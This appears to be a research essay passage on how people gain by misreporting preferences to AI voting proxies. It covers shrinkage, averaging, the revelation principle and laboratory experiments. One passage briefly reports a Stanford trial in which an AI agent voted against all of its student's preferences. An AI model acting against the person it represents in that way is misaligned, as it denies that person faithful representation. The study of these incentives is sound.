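Without the assumption about separate cases, a voter can gain by misreporting. Suppose a charity has two donations, and each can go to a northern or a southern pantry. A volunteer who will drive both would most like them both to go north, would accept both going south, and likes a split route least. If the other votes send one donation south regardless of her vote and tie on the other, she does better to vote for the south, although she prefers the northern pantry for each.

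Wojtowicz and colleagues also adapt an equivalent description of strategyproofness from earlier work in economics. Once everyone else has reported, each report a participant could make leads to some outcome, and these outcomes form the participant's menu. A procedure is strategyproof if and only if honest participants always get their favourite item on their menu. When a proxy has learned from a few answers, an honest participant may not get that favourite, even under majority voting.

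### When the model is too simple for its owner

Ben puts children first and otherwise counts only the number of people. His proxy uses the linear score, whose only parameter, *r*, is the penalty per decade of age. In each of three cases, a car can save either two people or one person who is 40 years younger. The linear score gives the pair a lead of 1 − 4*r* each time, so the proxy has to vote the same way in all three.

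Suppose four other participants wrote their own scoring rules, as some participants in *WeBuildAI* did, and those rules represent them exactly. The four participants split evenly over the child and agree on the other two cases.

| | Two people aged 50 or a child aged 10 | Two people aged 80 or one aged 40 | Two people aged 70 or one aged 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben wants to save | the child | the pair | the pair |
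| The other four votes | 2–2 | 4–0 for the pair | 4–0 for the pair |
| Result if Ben answers honestly | the pair, 3–2 | the pair, 5–0 | the pair, 5–0 |
| Result if Ben always picks the younger person | the child, 3–2 | the pair, 4–1 | the pair, 4–1 |

If Ben answers these three questions honestly, the best-fitting *r* is below 1/4, which agrees with two of his three answers. His proxy then votes for the pair every time, and he loses the case about the child. If he instead picks the younger person in every answer, his proxy votes for the younger person every time. Two of those votes go against what he wants, but the other four outvote his proxy in both cases, so Ben gets all three outcomes he wants.

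Ben's false answers make his proxy agree with him in one case instead of two, so this is not a correcting misreport. Neither fitting the proxy nor majority voting rewards the lie on its own. If Ben's proxy decided everything by itself, he would get two of the three outcomes by answering honestly and only one by lying. If his proxy were exact, majority voting would give him no reason to lie. The incentive appears when the two steps are combined, because the proxy is fitted to all of Ben's answers equally, while Ben only needs it to be right where its vote is pivotal.

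He does have to know where the others are evenly split. If they had also been evenly split over the 80-year-olds and the 70-year-olds, the lie would have lost him both of those cases and won him one.

Giving everybody the same simple model would prevent this particular lie. Each of the other proxies would then have to vote the same way in all three cases too, so Ben's proxy would decide either all of them or none, and he would want it to be right as often as possible. But the protection disappears when the cases have different tipping values. Suppose the other four linear proxies have an *r* of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and the three cases are these:

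- two people aged 80 or one aged 30, which flips at an *r* of 0.2;
- two people aged 90 or one aged 40, which also flips at 0.2;
- two people aged 30 or a child aged 10, which flips at 0.5.

Ben wants the car to save the pair in the first two cases and the child in the last. An *r* below 0.2 matches two of these answers, an *r* above 0.5 matches one, and anything in between matches none. Honest answers therefore give him a low *r*, say 0.1. The median of the five proxies is then 0.3, and Ben gets none of the outcomes he wants. If he answers as if his *r* were 0.8, the median rises to 0.6 and the car saves the child in the last case. Ben's preferences over the car's *r* have two peaks, so the median rule no longer protects against lying.

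The obvious remedy is to add features to the model. As Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, a linear score only has to be linear in the features the designer chooses, so adding a feature for children would let Ben's proxy represent him exactly. If the features still leave out something people care about, the guarantee applies only to the approximation, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave measuring that error to future work. Each added feature also needs questions that test it, and the average Moral Machine visitor already gave fewer answers than the model had features. With so few answers, a designer can keep the model too simple or fill the gaps with other people's answers.

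### Shrinkage towards the average

The usual way to fill the gaps is shrinkage, which moves each person's estimate part of the way to the population average. Suppose Dora's real *r* is 0.8, the average is 0.5, and the system gives each of them half the weight. Dora's proxy then holds an *r* of 0.65. If she answers as a person with an *r* of 1.1 would, it holds exactly 0.8. In general, if λ is the weight on her own answers and μ is the average, the report that makes her proxy accurate is

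$$\mu + \frac{r-\mu}{\lambda}$$

Designers shrink estimates because a few answers contain a lot of random error, and an estimate far from the average is more likely than others to be there by chance. Shrinkage makes proxies more accurate on average, but less accurate for people who really are unusual. Dora knows she is one of them and the designer does not, so she can remove the bias while keeping the protection against random error.

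With more answers, she has less to correct. The figures below use the standard formula for λ and assume that ten answers get half the weight.

| Number of answers | Weight on Dora's answers | Her proxy's *r* if she is honest | Report that gives her proxy an *r* of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 3/4 | 0.725 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 9/10 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Whether Dora's report of 1.1 counts as manipulation depends on what she would report if nobody else were voting. If her proxy alone decided every case, she would still report 1.1, because that makes it decide as she would. The same is true under majority voting if the linear score fits her, since she then wants her proxy to be accurate. But suppose the car averages the proxies and two other proxies each have an *r* of 0.5. Her proxy then needs an *r* of 1.4 to bring the average to 0.8, so she has to report 2.3. This overstates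 her real value by 1.5, of which 0.3 corrects the shrinkage and 1.2 exploits the averaging.

It seems fair to count only the report of 1.2 as manipulation. Correcting the shrinkage gives the other participants no complaint they wouldn't also have with an exact proxy. But a procedure that rewards this correction isn't strategyproof, and it favours people who know how the system works. The designer also can't separate the two motives in the data, because a report of 1.1 looks the same whether it comes from Dora or from a person whose real value is 1.1.

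Honest participants can lose a great deal from shrinkage. Suppose 60 per cent of participants have an *r* of 0.8 and 40 per cent have 0.05, which makes the average 0.5. If each proxy puts half the weight on the person's answers and half on the average, the proxies hold 0.65 and 0.275. When the car must choose between three people aged 50 and one aged 20, the tipping value is 2/3. Sixty per cent of participants would save the 20-year-old, but every proxy votes for the three. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) describes the same narrowing in text that people produce with AI tools. The output drifts towards the AI's default, so it varies less than the users' own preferences.

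If many people exaggerate to correct for shrinkage, the designer may change the weights. Suppose the system puts a weight of 1/2 on each person's answers because people's real values vary as much as the errors do. If everyone doubles their distance from the average, the differences between people appear to have four times the variance of the errors, and a system that sets its weights from the data raises the weight to 4/5. Dora's report of 1.1 then gives her proxy an *r* of 0.98, which is too high. By this formula, the adjustments settle when everyone overstates their distance from the average by about 47 per cent. The proxies are then right on average, but only because everyone exaggerates by the same proportion, and anyone who answers honestly still gets a proxy that is too close to the average.

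### Choosing how much to reveal

The designer decided how much weight Dora's answers got. In the game that Chen and colleagues study, two team members decide this for themselves, by choosing how much to reveal to their AI representatives. If a member's real preference is θ and they reveal a share α of their information, the preference their representative expresses is, on average,

$$\lambda(\alpha)\,\theta + \big(1-\lambda(\alpha)\big)\,\mu$$

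This is the shrinkage formula again, with μ as the AI's initial guess and a weight that rises as the member reveals more. The team's decision is the average of what the two representatives express.

With the cost function from the paper's simulations, the benefit of revealing a little more equals the member's distance from μ multiplied by the distance between the decision and what the member wants. The cost of starting to reveal is 1, so a member stays silent if this product is less than 1 before they have revealed anything. Suppose there are two members, Alice and Bob. Alice wants a decision 3 units above μ, and Bob wants a decision 1.5 units above or below it.

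| Bob wants | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Decision | Decision if both voted in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 above μ | 81% | nothing | 1.22 above | 2.25 above |
| 1.5 below μ | 85% | 70% | 0.75 above | 0.75 above |

When Alice and Bob want to move the decision in the same direction, Alice's disclosure moves it to 1.22, only 0.28 from Bob's ideal. His product is about 0.4, so he leaves the disclosing to her. If both had voted in person, the decision would have been 0.75 from each of their ideals. Instead, Bob ends up closer to his ideal and Alice ends up 1.78 from hers.

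When the two want to move the decision in opposite directions, each disclosure by one takes it further from what the other wants, which makes the other's next disclosure more valuable. Both keep revealing until the burden becomes too great, and the decision still lands at the midpoint even though their distances from μ differ.

Chen and colleagues prove in general that opposed members reveal more than aligned members at the same distances from μ. They also show that using representatives never brings the decision closer to the preferences of the team as a whole than voting in person would, although it may be worthwhile if voting in person takes enough effort. In the example where Alice and Bob agree on the direction, that effort would have to outweigh 1.9 units of loss for each of them.

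In this game members can withhold information but can't lie. This limits them severely, because disclosure can only move a representative from μ towards the member's real preference, not past it. With Bob silent, Alice would need her representative to express a preference 6 units above μ to move the average the 3 units she wants. If she could lie to it, she would have the usual reason to exaggerate under averaging, so competition between opposed members might produce exaggeration instead of disclosure. A system that requires everyone to answer the same questions has the reverse problem, since participants can lie but can't easily stay silent.

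### What limits a liar

Dora's correction works only if she can report 1.1. *The Model Selection Curse* analyses a person who can answer only yes or no when asked whether they have some trait, such as smoking. A statistician estimates from other people's data how the trait affects what people want, then uses the person's answer to choose a setting for them. Both want the setting to suit the person. Suppose people without the trait want a setting of 0 and people with it want 1, and shrinkage changes the two settings to 0.2 and 0.8. A person with the trait would like to overstate it, but can only answer honestly and get 0.8 or lie and get 0.2. The paper proves that if the data contain no random errors, shrinkage of this kind never makes lying the better choice.

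Random errors can change this if the statistician also drops traits that seem unimportant. Suppose the statistician has data on one person with the trait and one without, and each number is too low by 1 three quarters of the time and too high by 3 the rest of the time. The real difference between the two groups is again 1, and the statistician ignores the trait unless the estimated difference is at least 4. The estimate reaches 4 only when the number for the person with the trait is too high and the other is too low. The settings are then 4 for people who say yes and −1 for people who say no. A person with the trait wants a setting of 1, so they do better by saying no.

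The person should therefore answer as if the statistician will use the trait, because otherwise the answer makes no difference. In this example, the statistician uses it only when the data greatly exaggerate its effect. Honesty remains optimal if errors in both directions are equally likely. If they are lopsided, collecting more data does not solve the problem as long as the penalty for including a trait stays the same. Statisticians normally lower the penalty as the data grow, but the paper leaves open whether they lower it fast enough.

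A questionnaire with several questions gives a liar more choice. Ana's three comparisons can only show which of four ranges her *r* falls in, with boundaries at 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Suppose the system gives her proxy the middle of that range and averages it with the two other reports, 0.1 and 0.15. If Ana answers honestly, her proxy's *r* is about 0.42 and the average is 0.22. She can no longer give her proxy an *r* of 0.8, but reversing one answer gives it 0.75 and raises the average to 0.33, close to the 0.35 she wants. A coarse questionnaire removes her reason to lie only if every false answer it allows would overshoot 0.35 by at least as much as the honest average falls short of it.

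Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel, which prevents one kind of exaggeration, but people who would honestly waver can still exaggerate by answering more consistently. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this opportunity shrinks as honest raters become more decisive, with the result of pooled training approaching that of a strategyproof rule exponentially fast. Fixing the questions in advance also helps, because adaptive questions can reveal how others answered, but fixed questions still need to cover every feature that matters.

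Simple models like the one that misrepresented Ben also make some lies harder. Under the Borda count, the rival a voter would gain most by ranking insincerely low may differ from case to case, but a proxy has to lower all these rivals with one set of weights. Suppose a food charity's proxies score each recipient by poverty plus *w* times nearness, both on a scale from 0 to 4, and a volunteer's real *w* is 1.

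| | Favourite (poverty, nearness) | Rival | Weak option | Values of *w* that bury the rival and keep the favourite first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First donation | (3, 3) | (1, 4) | (4, 0) | between 1/3 and 3/4 |
| Second donation | (3, 3) | (4, 1) | (0, 4) | between 4/3 and 3 |

The volunteer could bury both rivals if she cast a separate ballot for each donation, but her proxy can bury only one, because no *w* falls in both ranges.

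This protection is hard to keep while improving the model. A proxy with many more features, or one that follows written instructions, could represent Ben's view of children, but it could also follow an instruction to rank nearby recipients last only when a particular rival is among them. Greater flexibility brings the system closer to the exact proxies that make honesty optimal in two-way majority votes, but under Borda with three or more options it brings the system closer to an ordinary election, where burying works.

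### Proxies that vote strategically for their owners

If strategic voting helps voters but is hard to do well, a proxy could do it for its owner. Participants would answer honestly, and each proxy would work out the most effective ballot. Economists call the general argument for this kind of design the revelation principle. If people using some procedure would settle on particular strategies, a designer can build those strategies into the procedure and ask people for their real preferences instead. The results stay the same, and people have no reason to lie as long as the others are honest, because the procedure already uses the strategy they would have chosen.

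This works for averaging within fixed limits, because Renault and Trannoy's median with fixed ballots gives the same result from honest reports as averaging gives from strategic ones. Suppose the car averages reports of *r* between 0 and 1, and the three participants want 0.1, 0.15 and 0.35. Strategic proxies would report 0, 0 and 1, which average to 1/3. The median of the honest reports and the fixed ballots is also 1/3.

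In general, the principle gives a weaker guarantee. Together, strategic proxies and their voting rule form a single procedure that takes people's preferences and returns a winner. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to this procedure under the same conditions as to any other voting rule. When they hold, somebody can sometimes gain by lying to their own proxy, unless one participant is a dictator.

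In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) show how such lies work. They study software agents that play a game repeatedly for their users, each learning from experience how to maximise the payoffs its user has entered. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit.

| What the firms tell their agents | Quantities | Real profits |
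|---|---|---|
| Both say a unit costs 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 each |
| One says 3/8, the other says 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/32 for the firm that lies, 1/64 for the other |
| Both say 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 1/50 each |

A firm that understates its costs makes its own agent produce too much. The other agent responds by producing less, which more than makes up for the loss. The agent could not find this strategy itself, because it only learns the best reply to what the other agent does, but its owner can anticipate how the other agent will react. When both firms reason this way, they settle on reporting 2/5, and both earn less than if they had been honest.

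The same thing can happen in a vote. Suppose three groups each have one proxy, with 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the vote, and the option with the most votes wins. The largest group wants C. One of the smaller groups ranks the options A, B, C and the other B, A, C. The smaller groups can beat C only if one group's proxy votes for the other group's first choice. If the first small group tells its proxy that it ranks B last, the proxy will never vote for B. The other small group's proxy then does best to vote for A, which wins. But if both small groups lie this way, neither proxy will vote for the other group's first choice, and C wins.

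These examples are consistent with the revelation principle, which applies when a designer knows which strategies people would settle on and builds all of them into one procedure. The principle doesn't imply that separate proxies, each pursuing the preferences its owner entered, will amount to such a procedure. Here either small group could give way, so even a designer who knew everyone's preferences would have to choose which one does.

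Learning agents can undo a guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves do best to bid what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan report from a companion study that when learning agents bid, users can gain by misstating that value. In a first-price auction, where people who bid for themselves have reason to bid less than the item's value, users prefer to tell their agents the truth. For votes between two options, where voters can't gain by voting strategically, this favours a proxy that simply votes for the option its owner prefers.

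A participant whose proxy is a language model may not know which kind they have. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) sets out a test in which a model receives a voter's preferences, the voting rule and information about the election, and must choose a ballot. The test compares that ballot with the one that would give the voter the best outcome, and varies whether the prompt describes the voter as sincere, strategic, civic-minded or expert.

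Ana's best answers depend on whether her proxy is strategic. If the car averages the reports and her proxy passes on whatever *r* it learns, she gains by answering as if her *r* were 0.8. But suppose her proxy is strategic and expects the others to report 0.1 and 0.15. If she tells it her real value of 0.35, it reports 0.8. If she has already exaggerated to 0.8, it reports 2.15, and the car ends up with an *r* of 0.8. That is three times as far from her real value as 0.2, the result if neither she nor her proxy had exaggerated.

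## 2015 to 2026: experiments on whether people change their answers to steer a model

Ana, Cleo and Dora knew how their systems worked and could calculate how much to lie. Real people may not notice that a lie would help, may misjudge how big a lie to tell, or may prefer to tell the truth. They may also change their answers for reasons other than gain.

### Students who wanted to move a line

The clearest evidence that people misreport for gain comes from a laboratory experiment in Valencia, reported in *Strategic behavior in regressions* (Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz, 2012; published in a journal in 2015). The experiment put 96 students in much the same position as Zara's shop managers, who wanted a fitted line to predict what their own shops needed.

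The students played in groups of eight for 48 rounds. In each round, the software gave every student in a group a different "income" from 2 to 16, then added a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 to produce a private number. Students could report anything from 0 to 24 as their private number. The software fitted a straight line to the eight reports and paid each student 5 points minus the distance between the line's prediction and their actual private number, but never less than zero. Ten points were worth a euro, and students earned about 17 euros on average.

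Half the groups used least squares. The other half used the resistant line, which is fitted only to the reports of the three students with the lowest incomes and the three with the highest. It passes through one report in each trio, with one above it and one below. Like the median, this method is strategyproof.

| Average result | Least squares | Resistant line |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between a student's report and true number | 2.79 | 1.32 |
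| Slope of the fitted line (true value 1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Starting height of the line (true value 0) | 1.45 | −0.10 |
| Points per student per round | 2.91 | 3.26 |

Students misreported about twice as much when lying could earn them more points. If everyone had been honest, least squares would have earned them about 3.6 points a round. On average they earned less than that because they tried to outdo each other.

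Incentives can't explain the gap of 1.32 under the resistant line, because nobody could gain by misreporting. Perote and colleagues had expected some misreporting here, since many students would not realise that honesty was best. The resistant line ignores the reports of students with incomes of 8 and 10, yet their average gap was 1.34, almost the same as the 1.31 for the students whose reports counted. If students made as many pointless changes under least squares, only about half of the gap of 2.79 there was a response to the incentive.

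Students also chose the size of their lies poorly. Under least squares, a student with an income of 16 has a leverage of 0.42 and must exaggerate by 2.4 to move their own prediction by 1. At an income of 8, the leverage is only 0.13, so the student must exaggerate by 7.6 to move it as far. Correcting a typical error at that income would take a lie of about 11, which the limits on reports often rule out. Although students with an income of 8 needed larger lies, their average gap was only 2.80, compared with 4.23 at an income of 16. Perote and colleagues suggest that the gap grew with income because students expected others to manipulate the slope.

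The limits on reports probably also helped flatten the line. A student whose true number is 2 can overstate it by 22 but understate it by only 2, while one whose number is 16 has more room to go down than up. Exaggeration therefore tends to raise the low end of the line and lower the high end.

These students had unusually good conditions for lying. The instructions for least squares included two worked examples of a profitable lie. In one, a student raised their payoff from 0.7 to 3.9 points by reporting 2.3 instead of 10. Students also saw the fitted line and their own payoff after every round. A person who trains a proxy may get no such example and only one attempt. The private numbers also came from a computer, so students could misreport them without misstating a moral belief.

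### Turning down money to teach an AI

When people express their own values, they sometimes change their behaviour to teach a model even if they gain nothing. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

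In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. These participants saw a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

Players who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than the other players did, but the two groups treated higher offers alike. Rejecting a low offer cost little, because the researchers paid each player 5 per cent of the result of one randomly chosen round. Rejecting $2 gave up 10 cents if that round was chosen, or less than half a cent on average. The follow-up session paid 15 per cent, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could have earned the player an extra 45 cents in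 the round that counted. These players might therefore have rejected low offers to get better ones for themselves later.

The second experiment, with about 335 people, added a group who trained an AI that only other people would meet. This group also rejected more low offers than the players who trained nothing, and about as many as those who expected to meet the AI themselves. Personal gain from the AI's later offers can't explain this. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want to make AI fair, but they note that players may have hoped others would return the favour. The repeated reminders may also have affected players by making them feel observed.

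It is hard to say whether these rejections were misreports. Many of the players would presumably have accepted the same offers if no AI had been learning from them, so their answers were poor evidence of how they normally behave. The answers may still have reliably shown how the players wanted an AI to behave, which could be the better thing for a proxy to learn. For example, a volunteer who usually sends food to the nearest pantry because she is tired might want her proxy to send it where people need it most.

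Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, reversed the incentive in three experiments. Players trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make later. Accepting low offers earned a player more immediately and could also teach the AI to accept low offers, making it easier to exploit in the next session. Players still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that players relied on intuition instead of working out what would earn them more, though players might also have understood the opportunity and disliked it.

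### Choices that train a model of one person

In the ultimatum games, players knew only that an AI would learn from them, not how. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval came closer to proxy voting in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (2022). They fitted a model to a single person's answers and let it make a real decision.

An experiment in Frankfurt paired 322 students. One student in each pair chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money, while the other had no say. A random forest, which predicts choices by combining many decision trees, learned from these choices and made a 31st, between options neither student had seen. The pair received the money from one of the 30 choices, drawn at random, and from the model's choice.

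All 161 deciders knew this before they started. The researchers varied what else the model would affect.

| Condition | Deciders | What the model's choices affected |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 | The current pair |
| Externality | 34 | Also a future pair, whose model learned partly from the same answers |
| Offspring | 30 | As above, and each student also received half of what their counterpart in the future pair got from the model |
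| Offspring Switch | 31 | As above, but with a 50 per cent chance of exchanging the two students' extra payments |
| Switch | 32 | The current pair, with a 50 per cent chance of exchanging the payments from the model's choice |

In the Offspring Switch condition, where deciders might receive the share belonging to the person with no say, they picked the selfish option less often and were more willing to give up money to raise the pair's total. They did not become more generous just because their answers would affect strangers, or because they would share in the future decider's earnings.

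A purely self-interested decider had reason to make only a small shift of this kind, because 90 per cent of their expected earnings in that condition still depended on what their own role received. Klockmann and colleagues find the change too large for someone maximising only their own payment, and suggest that uncertainty about the future made deciders look beyond their immediate interests. The shift looks more like a change in what people thought was fair than a lie to the model.

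With about 30 deciders in each condition, the researchers planned to detect shifts of around 7 percentage points, so they could have missed smaller ones. Even the baseline deciders knew they were training a model, so the experiment can't show whether this knowledge alone changed their answers.

Most deciders also had little reason to exaggerate. In the baseline, a decider's model made the choice alone, so there were no other votes to outweigh, and a false answer could help only by correcting the model's errors.

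### Can people predict what their answers teach?

People can correct such errors or exploit an average only if they have some idea of how their answers will change the model. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) offers indirect evidence that this is hard to predict. Its 267 subjects each made 13 choices between lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. The researchers gave the choices to one agent and the instructions to another, both based on the language model Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the agents on 13 new choices that the subjects also made themselves.

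The agent given a subject's choices predicted 74 per cent of the new ones correctly, compared with 71 per cent for the agent given the instructions. An agent with no information about the subject reached 65 per cent. Thirteen honest answers therefore improved the predictions by only nine percentage points, which suggests that a few false answers would often have a modest effect.

Subjects also had to choose which of their two agents would act for them, with real money at stake. When one agent was more accurate, 56 per cent of subjects picked it, which is not reliably better than guessing. But 82 per cent of all subjects picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so poor choices came mainly from misjudging the agents' accuracy.

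A person who can't tell which agent represents them better would probably struggle to choose a lie as precise as Dora's report of 1.1. A participant who can both answer questions and write instructions also may not know which the agent will follow when they conflict. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both kinds of information and the two pointed to different choices, Claude followed the written instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49 per cent. The same exaggerated instruction might therefore work with one model and have much less effect with another.

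But some lies don't require such predictions. Cleo only had to pick the pedestrians every time, and the ultimatum players could reason, without knowing how the AI learned, that rejecting low offers might discourage them. Ellis and Huang's experiment also doesn't show how well people could deceive a model if they tried, because its subjects had no opponent and were trying to describe themselves accurately.

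*Training AI to Govern for Us* (2026), written by an instructor with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes a classroom trial at Stanford that came closer to an actual vote. Thirty undergraduates first gave their views on ten shareholder proposals. They then trained AI agents by answering questions, debating with the agents or writing out their principles. On average, the agents matched 62 per cent of the students' original votes, compared with about half for guessing, and two agents matched all ten.

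The following week, the agents voted together on three divisive proposals and could buy each other's votes with tokens. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and saved the tokens for the other two. Another voted against all of its student's preferences. The students could watch but not intervene.

The account mentions no student who misled an agent to get a better result. The students had little reason to, since the training exercise rewarded accuracy and the tokens were worth nothing outside the game. But one student, whose agent changed sides on the issue she cared about most, suspected that she had not trained it to hold her position firmly enough under pressure. If she trained it again, she might overstate how strongly she felt. That would be a correcting misreport if she only wanted the agent to keep to her position, although the overstatement might also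 make the agent bargain harder than she would.

### Why false answers are hard to detect

Perote and colleagues could measure every lie because their software had assigned the true numbers. The designer of a proxy system cannot do this, because the designer has only the answers people give.

Cleo's exaggeration would be hard to detect from her answers. She needed to pick the pedestrians 17 times out of 20. About 11 per cent of honest people who, like her, favour the pedestrians 70 per cent of the time would pick them at least 17 times by chance, and people who really favour them 85 per cent of the time would average 17. A designer who rejected every set of answers with 17 or more would exclude many honest participants, and Cleo could avoid rejection by stopping at 16.

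Consistency checks may flag honest people and miss those who misreport strategically. Ellis and Huang included choices that test a standard theory of decisions under risk. The theory implies, for example, that a person who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it if the chances of winning both shrink by the same factor. Three quarters of the subjects violated the theory at least once, and 23 per cent did so three or four times. They had no reason to lie, but a system that checked for consistency might have treated their answers as suspicious. But a participant who answers every question from the same false preference vector gives perfectly consistent answers.

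A designer could also ask the same questions when nothing depends on the answers, and compare the two sets. Ellis and Huang and the Stanford instructors both collected their comparison answers without telling people that the answers would be used to test the agents. But a comparison made after training can miss the change, because people may keep giving their changed answers. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) invited players back after they had trained an AI and told them that their new responses would not train anything. The players kept up their changed behaviour, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

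Asking beforehand has the opposite problem, because people may honestly change their minds while they train the model, as one of the food charity's volunteers did. The Stanford instructors write that they and their students were unsure what they thought about many of the issues. Sometimes the AI suggested a principle that felt right once they read it, and sometimes it seemed to be doing the thinking for them.

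Misreporting is easier to detect in a group than in an individual. If a designer tells a random half of the participants that their answers will train voting proxies and tells the rest that their answers are only for research, a difference between the halves shows that knowing about the training affects people's answers. Treiman and colleagues used this kind of comparison. However, it can't identify who changed their answers, and a difference could reflect a wish to teach the model as well as a wish to win. The designer would also have to keep the promise to the research half and leave their answers out of the system.

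### An experiment with proxies that vote

None of these experiments pays people based on decisions made by a vote among proxies they trained. Researchers could fill this gap by assigning people preferences, as in the Valencia experiment, and training each person's proxy on their answers to a questionnaire.

The researchers could give each person a value of *r*, the penalty per decade of age, and pay them for every decision in 50 unseen cases that agrees with it. Each person would answer 20 pairwise comparisons, and the system would fit a proxy to those answers. The researchers could then vary the fitting step and the aggregation rule separately.

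The table covers a person in Dora's position, whose *r* is 0.8 while the population average and the two other proxies are all at 0.5. It gives the *r* that her answers should express if she wants the best decisions. When the majority decides, the other two proxies outvote hers whatever she says, but the values shown would never do worse than any others if the others' views changed.

| What decides each case | Proxy follows her answers exactly | Proxy moves her answers halfway to the average |
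|---|---|---|
| Her proxy alone | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| A majority of the three proxies | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| The average of the three proxies | 1.4 | 2.3 |

If people express higher values in the right-hand column than in the left, they are correcting the proxy. If they express higher values in the bottom row than in the two rows above, they are exploiting the average. Some comparisons would have to flip at an *r* above 2.3, such as four people against one person a decade younger, which flips at 3. Otherwise people could not express the largest lies, and the researchers might conclude that people were being honest when the questionnaire had only limited their answers.

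Experimenters could measure how much manipulation depends on knowing what other people's proxies have learned by giving only some participants that information. They could also show only some participants a worked example of a lie that benefits the person telling it. This would separate people who can follow such a strategy from those who can discover one.

Assigned preferences would not show whether people would lie about their own moral views. A second version could use real opinions, with a randomly chosen group answering for research only. Comparing aggregation rules would then help distinguish the motives. People who want to teach the model to be fair should change their answers in much the same way whether the system averages the proxies or has them vote on each pair. People who exaggerate to win should do so mainly under averaging, and the answers of those on opposite sides of an issue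 should move further apart.
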